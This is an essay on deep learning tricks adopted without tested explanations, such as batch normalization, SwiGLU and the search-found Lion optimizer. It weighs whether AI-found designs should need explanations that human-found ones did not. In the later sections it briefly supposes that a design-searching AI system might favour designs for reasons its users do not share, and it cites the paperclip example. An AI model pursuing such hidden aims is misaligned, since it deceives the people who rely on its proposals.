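# Unexplained tricks in deep learning and the case for requiring explanations of AI-designed systems

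## Tricks that worked before anyone could explain them

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and nearly all current AI systems, including large language models, use it. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training starts with more or less random weights. The computer runs a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, with the learning rate setting how far. Training a large model may repeat this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

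People have to make many choices before the training cycle can start. The architecture is the fixed plan of which layers the network has, in what order, and what each one computes. An activation function is a simple formula applied to each number as it passes between layers. ReLU, for years the usual choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of weights. Adam, long the standard one, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the step size for each weight. The training recipe is everything else, such as the learning rate and how it falls over time, the mini-batch size, how the data is shuffled, and any penalty on large weights. Each of these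 separable parts is a design component.

A trick is a design choice that engineers adopt because it improves results, without an accepted explanation of why it does. Some of the most widely used components in deep learning are tricks. AI systems now find such components too, which has raised the question of whether to impose a legibility requirement. Under this rule, people could use a design that no person devised only once they had an explanation of it that they could follow and check. Whether that would be a double standard depends partly on how the field has treated tricks that people invented.

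### Batch normalization and its explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a standard scale. For each unit, the layer takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that the unit produces across the $m$ examples of a mini-batch, computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and replaces each value:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

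The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. After training, fixed averages replace the mini-batch figures, so the output for one image no longer depends on the other images in its batch.

Google's Inception network needed 31 million training steps to correctly classify 72.2% of the validation images in ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories. Batch normalization alone cut that to 13.3 million. Ioffe and Szegedy then raised the learning rate fivefold, removed two other components, weakened the penalty on large weights by a factor of five, lowered the learning rate six times faster as training went on, shuffled the examples more thoroughly and distorted the images less. That version needed 2.1 million steps, the source of the paper's well-known figure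 of "14 times fewer". Batch normalization by itself accounts for a factor of a little over two, but it also made the higher learning rate possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy tried that rate on the original network, its parameters grew until they overflowed.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Statisticians use "covariate shift" to describe cases where the inputs a system meets have a different distribution from the ones it learned on. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that something similar happens inside a network during training. Each layer takes its inputs from the layers below, and because those layers keep changing, the layer must keep readjusting to inputs whose distribution has moved. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of each layer's inputs, which they said reduces this shift.

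They checked this on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 100 units. Over 50,000 training steps, they tracked the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer. The distribution of those inputs stayed much steadier with batch normalization than without it, and the normalized network was also more accurate. This supports half of the claim, since the shift decreased and training improved. But batch normalization also changed other things, including the scale of the gradients, and the measurement could not show which change improved training.

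The explanation that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift caught on anyway. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used it as their main example of speculation that readers take for explanation. They pointed out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in distribution that was supposed to shrink, so the central claim was too vague to be true or false. A later paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. Lipton and Steinhardt admitted to doing similar things in their own work.

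### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi had already voiced unease about this at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Accepting a test-of-time award he shared with Ben Recht for an older paper, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) interprets this as a complaint about methods that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly. The post adds that alchemists apparently made plenty of useful discoveries too.

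Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. In his view, theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only after it has become useful. By his account, the attitude behind the charge had led the field to drop neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because they had no guarantee of convergence. The field favoured methods with tidier mathematics instead, which he compared to looking for lost keys under the streetlight when one knows they fell somewhere else.

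Rahimi conceded more in *Response to Yann LeCun* than his speech might suggest, writing that alchemical approaches are important and that "they speed us up." He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" to help people pass on what they had learned about small building blocks, rather than mathematics for its own sake. The habit at the time was to discuss how whole models worked. In a follow-up the next year, reported in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. Rahimi had also written that alchemy is fine for a photo-sharing service, but that AI had since become too important for it.

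LeCun's historical examples are a good argument against banning what nobody can yet explain, but weaker evidence that an explanation will be found. One was found in each of his examples, sometimes generations later, and until then people had to use the early machines without it. Rahimi never showed that the missing theory had done any particular harm. The two men disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested, and the kind of simple experiment on a single component that Rahimi had asked for came a few months later.

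### Putting the shift back

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) cites Rahimi and Recht's talk as having raised the same puzzle. The paper tests the explanation that batch normalization works by steadying each layer's inputs. The researchers kept batch normalization but made the inputs unsteady again. If the explanation is right, the network should lose the benefit of the method.

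They trained a standard image network of the VGG type on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, for 15,000 steps in three versions: plain, with batch normalization, and with batch normalization followed by noise. They added the noise separately to every activation of every example. Its mean was not zero and its variance was not one, and both changed at every training step, so each unit's input distribution kept changing. If Ioffe and Szegedy's account were right, this should have severely harmed training. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and both did much better than the plain network, even though the noisy network's distributions were less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all. So a large enough shift can do damage, but protecting against such shifts is not how batch normalization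 speeds up ordinary training, or at least not the main way.

Santurkar and colleagues tried a broader definition of the shift, since a defender of the original account could object that mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. They computed one layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it, and measured the difference. A large difference means that the updates changed the layer's task. By this measure, networks with batch normalization shifted about as much as plain ones, or more. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, chosen because it is easier to analyse, the plain version showed almost no shift throughout training, while the two gradients in the normalized version were nearly unrelated, yet the normalized version trained far better.

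Their own account was about the shape of the loss. One can picture the loss as a landscape in which position stands for the weights and height for the error. Batch normalization, they argued, makes this landscape smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step and the optimizer can safely take larger ones. Early in training, the gradient changed far less along its own direction in normalized networks, by close to two orders of magnitude. They also proved a bound for a single layer. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss of the plain network, $\widehat{\mathcal{L}}$ for the loss once a batch normalization layer follows the outputs $y_j$, $\hat{y}_j$ for the normalized outputs and $\sigma_j$ for the standard deviation of the outputs over the batch. Then

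$$\left\|\nabla_{y_j}\widehat{\mathcal{L}}\right\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\left\|\nabla_{y_j}\mathcal{L}\right\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, \nabla_{y_j}\mathcal{L}\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \nabla_{y_j}\mathcal{L}, \hat{y}_j\rangle^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the bound. Normalization removes the gradient's average over the batch and the part of the gradient that lines up with the outputs, which leaves a smaller gradient.

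The group also tried other ways of normalizing, which divide by different kinds of average and make the input distributions shift more than in a plain network. Networks using these methods trained about as well as those using batch normalization, and in the linear network one of the methods did better. It matters which explanation is right because anyone who believed in internal covariate shift would have rejected these methods without testing them.

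Later work has cast doubt on the smoothness account. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, measured the curvature of the whole landscape directly. Removing batch normalization made the landscape sharper in deeper ResNets, as Santurkar and colleagues would predict, but flatter in the 20-layer version. Yao and colleagues also objected that the proof covers one layer at a time and ignores how layers interact. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) compares two networks that differ only in how they compute the batch normalization statistics. Their greatest curvature is almost the same, but they train at vastly different speeds.

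*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) poses the most pointed challenge to the 2018 account. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ tends to become unstable where curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. In the paper's experiments, curvature climbed to about that value and stayed there, with or without batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues' 2018 data fit this pattern. At a step size of 0.1, where $2/\eta$ is 20, the smoothness measure hovered around 20 for their VGG networks both with and without batch normalization. Another of their plots showed a large gap between the two kinds of network, but they had measured it over a distance 30 times longer than the optimizer's steps. At the true step length, the gap vanished. The 2021 experiments used small datasets and mostly computed the gradient on all the data at once, which is not how people train large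 models. The long-distance gap may also still explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps, so part of the 2018 account could survive.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement explanation. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) calls a full theoretical understanding of batch normalization's stabilizing effect an open question, and *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes another explanation, that normalization limits a network's capacity. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats internal covariate shift and smoothing as complementary views and prefers smoothing because it is easier to test. The 2015 explanation, internal covariate shift, is still taught. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) uses it to introduce batch normalization, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November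 2026) presents batch normalization as the remedy for it.

### SwiGLU, which came with no explanation

Five years after batch normalization, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, skipped the reason altogether. The Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. In the common form, a feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights, applies ReLU and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced the first half of this with the product of two separate transformations of the same input:

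$$\text{FFN}_{\text{ReLU}}(x) = \max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2, \qquad \text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = \left(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\right)W_2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One of the two transformations acts as a gate on the other. Shazeer took this gate from an older design, the gated linear unit (GLU), and tried it with several activation functions. The new layer has three matrices instead of two, so he narrowed it from 3,072 hidden units to 2,048, which kept the parameter count and the amount of computation the same.

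After 524,288 training steps, the error in predicting missing stretches of text, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A related variant, GEGLU, reached 1.633. Repeated shorter runs differed from each other by far less than the gap between SwiGLU and ReLU. Results on later tasks were more mixed. The average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.76 to 74.56, but the gain in exact answers on the SQuAD question-answering test was smaller than the usual difference between two runs. A version that kept the multiplication but had no activation function reached 1.648, so most of the improvement seems to come from the multiplication. The results don't show why multiplying helps, and Shazeer didn't guess, writing instead that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

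*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes to the Transformer, and SwiGLU and GEGLU again beat the plain version, with a final loss of about 1.81 against 1.865. By 2024 SwiGLU was the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), though engineers also found that it could destabilize training at low numerical precision. In May 2026, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still called the reasons for SwiGLU's success "poorly understood", quoted Shazeer's joke, and proposed an explanation based on how the gate affects optimization.

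### What exactly is opaque

Both designs are easy to read. Each fits in a line or two of algebra, and a student can program either in an afternoon. When people call a design opaque, they may mean that nobody can follow the search that found it, that nobody can read the design itself, or that nobody knows why it works. A design can be opaque in one of these senses but not another, which is easiest to see when a machine found the design.

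Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, let a program look for a better optimizer. It started from AdamW, a version of Adam, and made random edits: insert a statement, delete one, alter a number or a variable. Candidates that trained small networks well became parents of the next ones. Each run produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, and the whole search took about 3,000 days of computing on Google's TPU chips. The winner still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and constants such as 0.899 and 1.109. The researchers pared it down to an optimizer they called Lion:

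$$u = \text{sign}\left(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g\right), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2) g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a running average of past gradients, $w$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of a pull towards zero. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so apart from that pull every weight moves by the same amount. The update takes fewer than ten lines of code.

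The search procedure is public and easy to describe, but no one can recover reasons for Lion's design from the steps of the search, because the edits were random and selected only by score. Chen and colleagues report that Lion needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW, gains more with larger batches, and had no statistically significant advantage on some large language and image-text datasets. Lion's code is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why a rule that discards the size of the gradient should do better than one that people carefully built to use it. Google used Lion in its search advertising.

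Some machine-made designs are unreadable. For example, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as optimizers, which leaves the update rule encoded in the network's weights. Chen and colleagues call these "black-box optimizers" and chose to search over programs instead, partly because people can analyse programs. Designs found by people don't always come with much explanation either. Shazeer took an existing gate, tried it with the activation functions available and reported which versions scored best. Publishing the code shows what a design is but doesn't explain why it works.

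### Description, rationale, tested explanation

An account of a design can be a description, a rationale or a tested explanation, in increasing order of depth. A description states what the design does. For batch normalization, this is the pair of formulas above, which nobody disputes. A rationale states why the designer thinks it works. A tested explanation names a cause that has survived an experiment that could have refuted it. SwiGLU was published in 2020 with only a description. Batch normalization was published with a rationale, internal covariate shift, which most readers understandably took for a tested explanation. It had a technical name and came from an established idea in statistics, it had led to a method that worked, and measurements had shown the shift falling.

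None of this tested the causal claim. The digit experiment could have shown that batch normalization fails to steady a layer's inputs, but not that steadier inputs are irrelevant to why the method works. Testing that required keeping the method while destroying the steadiness, and three years passed before anyone published an attempt. Yao and colleagues remark that the field often chooses architectural changes on the strength of "plausible but untested intuitions". Such intuitions can still be useful. The one behind batch normalization was mistaken, or at best badly incomplete, but it led to one of the most successful components in deep learning.

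A legibility requirement could therefore mean very different things. If a rationale were enough, batch normalization would have qualified in 2015 with an explanation that later failed its first serious test. If the rule required a tested explanation, engineers would have had to wait until at least 2018 to use it, and a strict examiner might still reject it given the measurements of 2019 and 2021.

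## The case for one standard for human and AI designs

Engineers used batch normalization for three years before anyone published a serious test of its explanation, and they adopted SwiGLU with no explanation at all. No rule prevented this, and defenders of the same-standard view start from that record. They argue that AI-found designs should have to pass the same tests as human-found designs, and no others. An AI-found design is a component or whole training recipe that an AI system or an automated search mainly proposed and selected. Defenders can borrow much of their argument from an older debate about whether courts, banks and hospitals may rely on algorithms whose workings nobody can follow.

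### The argument about decisions

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected to what they saw as a double standard in proposals for regulating AI. One proposal they criticized came from a UK House of Lords committee, which in a 2018 report thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affected someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. In fields such as law and medicine, it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if these were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human decision-makers in those fields could not meet such a standard either.

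Much of their evidence is about judges. Prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, even when they try their best to be impartial. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent that supports it. Appeal courts seldom disturb a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, so that part of the reasoning goes largely unexamined. A sentencing judge can state how much weight each factor received, but how the judge arrived at those weights remains obscure.

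Zerilli and colleagues supported a legal right to an explanation but disputed what kind of explanation was needed. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, and nobody expects them to describe their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argued that an algorithm's decisions should be explained at the same level, without having to describe the network's weights. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that trips at night had raised the predicted risk of an accident, and that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate if a tenth or less of the driving had been at night.

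Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in three steps:

1. People who make decisions are no more transparent than opaque AI systems that make them.
2. If so, it is wrong to complain that those systems explain too little.
3. So the complaint is wrong.

Hill does this to reject the second step, arguing that the hidden processes in AI may be more dangerous than those in people. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a double standard. Even without these objections, the second step assumes that human transparency is good enough. Someone who thinks courts explain too little could accept the first step and conclude that judges and algorithms should both explain more.

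People seem to apply different standards to human and AI designs. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that one team attributes the unease about algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. If the team is right, part of the demand for transparency rests on that mistake, though the demand could still be justified on other grounds.

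Zerilli and colleagues thought the standard should depend on the stakes. An algorithm can rule on millions of cases and a supreme court can bind a whole country, so they thought both should face the stricter standard. They would make an exception if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. A stricter standard for AI would then probably be fair, since those gains would be the reason for using it. They saw no such case for requiring more explanation from AI than from people, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

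### From decisions to designs

The same argument can be made about designs, with a more modest conclusion:

1. Engineers have long used tricks that people found, without a tested explanation, because the results were good.
2. An AI-found design is no more opaque than those tricks.
3. Two designs that are equally opaque, equally well tested and meant for the same use should face the same requirements, unless some further reason separates them.
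4. Therefore anyone who wants an explanation of the AI-found design alone owes a further reason.

The history of batch normalization and SwiGLU supports the first premise. The second holds for only some AI-found designs. The optimizer Lion is as easy to read as SwiGLU, but when a neural network serves as the optimizer, nobody can read its update rule. The argument does not cover such a design unless people have also been using something equally unreadable.

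The third premise is more convincing for designs than it was for decisions, because a design can be separated from whoever found it. If an engineer had guessed Lion's formula and the search program had found the same formula independently, the two versions would train networks identically. A rule that required an explanation for only one of them would have to be based on something outside the formula. A search through hundreds of thousands of candidates might be more likely to find one that scored well by luck, or the system doing the search might favour designs for reasons its users don't share. Either could count as the further reason that the conclusion requires.

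In other respects, the argument is weaker for designs than for decisions about people. A defendant who is refused bail wants reasons and may need them for an appeal, but nobody needs reasons for an activation function in that way. People mostly want a design explained so that they can predict what it will do in untested conditions, which requires knowing how it works. A statement of reasons like a judge's would give only a rationale, and the rationale for batch normalization was wrong about why it works.

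Batch normalization went unexplained because nobody had published the right experiment. The original argument also drew force from a different case, that of a judge, whose mind nobody can inspect. It seems unfair to demand of a machine what no person could provide. But Santurkar and colleagues' noise experiment could have been done before 2018, so the early history of batch normalization is evidence that the field was willing to tolerate the lack of an explanation, and only weak evidence that it couldn't have found one.

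The exception that Zerilli and colleagues allowed may also matter more here. An AI system that can propose a component can often run experiments on it too, perhaps far more than a small team would have the patience for. If so, asking for those experiments would be no more unfair than asking for accuracy from a system that can provide it.

Consistency also leaves open how high the common standard should be. People who hold the same-standard view would require no more explanation of AI designs than of human ones, which assumes that the old standard was good enough. The best evidence for this is that Rahimi, although he called machine learning alchemy, never pointed to any particular harm. That offers some reassurance about the tricks people have used so far.

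### Discovery and justification

An AI system might propose a new optimizer that is easy to read but was found through computations that nobody can reconstruct. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2023) draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. He argues that an opaque system can help with discovery without weakening the result, as long as the justification doesn't depend on the system.

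His first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature, but they had only a vague idea of what the link might be. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that the link existed. They then found that three measurements affected the network's error most: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity $\mu$, and another quantity $\lambda$. They used these to define a new property, the natural slope, $\text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Some specially constructed knots were counterexamples to the first version of the conjecture, so they revised it and proved the result. A reader can check the proof without knowing that a neural network was involved.

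Duede's other example is forecasting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Researchers compared forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85, so the theory was evidently missing something. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all of the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. In Duede's account, the improved theory is justified by its agreement with first principles, its help in explaining aftershocks and its better predictions, and nobody has to know whether the network represented any of those quantities internally.

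This is a good answer to anyone who objects to an AI-found design only because the search was opaque, but it gives less support to using the design unexplained. Both of Duede's examples end with something that people understand, a proof in one case and a physical theory in the other. A new optimizer usually comes with neither, only a record of good results. Duede says that evidence of this kind typically falls short of what most disciplines require, though he thinks it is enough for deciding which ideas to pursue. The same-standard view therefore depends a great deal on the quality of the tests that a design goes through after a person or an AI has found it.

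Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that even science can't require full transparency. He was replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that science depends on trust between researchers, and that researchers can't take informed responsibility for a tool when they don't know how it reaches its results. Peters answers that scientists' own minds are opaque, so if trust required a complete and accurate account of everything that led to a conclusion, no scientist could be trusted. He considers that result absurd and concludes that trust can't require such an account.

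Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the protein deposits she saw, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Most people would accept that as a strong justification, although it leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain. Peters thinks an opaque model could in principle come with the same three kinds of support.

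But he doesn't conclude that good results are enough, and he objects when Koskinen reads him that way. He sets five conditions for trusting the developers of an opaque model that scientists want to use. The model must be accurate. AI experts must have verified and validated it, and scientists in the relevant field must have helped to design and update it. Developers must keep monitoring and controlling it. Its outputs must have explanations that people can understand and that are sufficiently faithful to what the model does. He admits that current methods may be far from fully meeting these conditions.

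Peters was writing about models that classify scientific data, so his list doesn't neatly fit an activation function. If it were applied anyway, SwiGLU would have failed the last condition in 2020. Peters's argument supports the same-standard view against a demand for complete understanding, but it is closer to supporting a demand for some explanation.

### Drugs without a known mechanism

Medicine is the best precedent for using things nobody can explain, because lives depend on it and it has long done so openly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s. Its function is still unclear in important respects, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism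 of action (MoA)*, a review of ways to find out how drugs work. A rule against unexplained treatments would have withheld all three drugs from patients they helped.

Medicine also has examples of explanations that did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development are never approved, although most start with a plausible explanation of why they should work.

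Some writers argue that where knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful test of whether something works deserves more trust than a theory of why it should. They contrast medicine with structural engineering, where theory is complete enough for engineers to rely on it much of the time. Some of them suggest that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy in medical AI may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Deep learning looks more like medicine than structural engineering in this respect. Internal covariate shift, for example, was a plausible theory that failed when researchers tested it.

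How often regulators still accept an unexplained drug is a separate question from how often doctors once did. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2013 and 2023. They put the mechanism down as unclear for some drugs at both agencies, but for a much larger share in the United States:

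| Agency | New drugs approved | Mechanism unclear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 583 | 49 | 8.4% |
| EMA | 424 | 12 | 2.8% |

Most of the difference comes from the 185 drugs that only the FDA approved, of which 32 (17%) had an unclear mechanism. Among the FDA's other 398 approvals, the share was about 4%. Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept treatments that aren't fully understood, though the two agencies also receive different applications. On either count, an unexplained new drug is permissible and fairly unusual. The figures probably overstate how well medicine understands its drugs. "Enzyme inhibitor", the most common category at both agencies, describes what a drug does to a molecule, but doctors may still not know why that makes a patient better.

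Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how large that gap can be. It clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, so its immediate action was known. But its makers stopped both large trials early because success seemed unlikely, and later analyses of the data gave inconsistent results. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, accepting the fall in amyloid as a stand-in for benefit to patients. The EMA refused to approve it because it saw too little evidence that less amyloid meant better health and had concerns about safety. Ioffe and Szegedy's evidence for batch normalization had a similar gap between steadier inputs and better training.

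According to the review of drug mechanisms, the FDA doesn't require a company to know how a drug works if the drug is safe and shows some efficacy, although a well-understood mechanism may let the company shorten or skip the middle phase of trials. The labelling rule 21 CFR 201.57 (FDA, 2017) requires a prescription drug's label to summarize what is known about the drug's mechanism in the human body. If the mechanism is unknown, the label must state that this information is lacking. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) already contained a similar requirement, and its online edition, the eCFR, still lists a subsection for the mechanism.

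The same rule is much stricter about evidence that a drug works. Any clinical study that the label cites in support of a use must be adequate and well controlled, except for biological products, which have their own test. For most drugs, a company also needs a waiver to include promising results from animals or test tubes if controlled studies haven't shown that those results matter for safe and effective use.

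Mechanism does matter in the label's section on pregnancy. If a drug has a well-understood mechanism that might harm a developing fetus, the label must explain both the mechanism and the risk. Companies rarely run trials on pregnant women, so knowledge of how a drug works may be the only warning available. This suggests that testing can replace explanation only where somebody is able to run the test.

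### What training recipes lack

A similar disclosure rule for AI would be easy to write. Whoever publishes or uses a design would have to say whether its explanation is tested, plausible but untested, or missing. Shazeer's remark about divine benevolence would nearly have satisfied the rule, since it acknowledged that an explanation was missing. The rest of the precedent, beyond the label itself, would be harder to copy.

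A new drug has to pass controlled trials before it goes on sale, and an agency independent of the developer examines the results. This review can catch problems that the developer has an interest in overlooking. When the FDA considered roxadustat, a drug for anaemia in people with kidney failure, its developer had changed the analysis of the final trials after the fact, in ways that made the results look better. The FDA rejected the drug over its safety and asked for another trial. The EMA approved it but required the company to follow a risk management plan and keep submitting safety reports. When the FDA approved aducanumab, it required a further trial to confirm that patients benefited.

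No agency decides whether a training technique, such as a new optimizer, is ready for use, and no one has to collect reports of harm from it afterwards. The inventors usually choose the comparisons, run them and report the results. Other researchers may repeat the work, as they did for SwiGLU in 2021, but engineers don't have to wait for them before using the technique. Even if a company tests a finished model thoroughly before releasing it, it may not be able to tell which of the hundreds of choices behind the model caused a problem.

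In some ways, though, recipes are easier to test than drugs. A researcher can train the same network twice, with and without a component, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Small experiments are also cheap and don't require anyone's consent. But the largest models cost too much to train repeatedly, so engineers rely on results from smaller ones, and the score they measure may not reflect the effect that matters.

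The medical precedent therefore supports only part of the same-standard view. It is a good reason to let people use a design that nobody can explain, and it gives no reason to treat human and machine designs differently. But in medicine, a treatment could do without an explanation if it passed demanding tests that somebody else had checked. Batch normalization and SwiGLU never had to pass such tests, so a defender who relies on medicine is asking for a stricter standard than the field has applied to its own inventions.

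## The case for a higher standard for AI-found designs

Defenders of a higher standard want AI-found designs to come with an explanation even where human-found ones did not. To answer the argument from consistency, they must justify the difference. Philosophers have already defended a double standard for human and AI decisions, and some of their reasons apply better to designs than others do.

### Double standards for decisions

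Zerilli and colleagues thought that an algorithm, like a person, need only give reasons. They relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what a system does. Explanations from the physical stance use the laws of physics, and those from the design stance describe how the system's parts work together. Explanations from the intentional stance treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has any. Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments that intentional explanations are not always enough.

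Günther and Kasirzadeh call one argument for a higher standard the argument from determination, because an algorithm's design determines what it does. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, one would say the software believed that the plane was climbing and decided to correct it. This description omits the flaw that engineers would need to fix, the reliance on one sensor. Human behaviour sometimes also calls for an explanation of the underlying mechanism, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, but nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of a brain. Engineers can usually inspect an algorithm and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh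 conclude that people bear more responsibility for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default, though serious enough drawbacks could override that default.

Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes, systems whose reasons nobody can state even when nothing has gone wrong. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and takes 1,200 pixel values as input. One of the quantities that decide its answer might be

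$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

This doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs, so no intentional explanation is available. Other software can produce a readable approximation of the network's reasoning, but nobody can check whether the approximation is faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that until better tools exist, people have to ask for an explanation of the design.

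The argument from determination applies to training designs, but it gives no reason to treat AI-found ones differently. People designed the Boeing software. Günther and Kasirzadeh contrast an algorithm with a brain, whereas SwiGLU and Lion are both formulas that anyone can inspect and change. If people should explain one, they should explain the other. Part of the argument does favour asking more of AI, though. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that if someone can make a decision more transparent with reasonable effort and expense, that is a reason to do it. An automated search can record every candidate and its score, while an engineer following a hunch never leaves such a full record.

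The argument about black boxes applies to an optimizer that is itself a neural network, but hardly to one as short as Lion. Even for a neural-network optimizer, it may not justify requiring much, because a design-level account could consist of the architecture and how people trained it, which is only a description.

One of Hill's objections applies better to AI-found designs, because it concerns where a decision came from. He accepts that people are opaque, but argues that their hidden processes are stable, similar across people, and familiar from long experience. The hidden processes of AI systems change quickly and vary with the data, the programming and the goal. No judge's unconscious habits will lead to a decision to turn the universe into paper clips, the standard example of a machine that carries out an instruction disastrously. Hill's more ordinary example is an AI system that discriminates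 in ways people have not seen before and would not think to look for. He denies that this is a double standard, because he would not trust new kinds of people with decisions either if their minds varied as much as AI systems do.

Hill's argument gives a stronger reason to be careful about the person or system that chose a design than to worry about the design itself, since a published formula has no hidden process of its own. Defenders of a higher standard therefore need to show that AI and human invention differ in ways that affect the design or what people know about it, and they can point to four such differences.

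### More designs than people can explain

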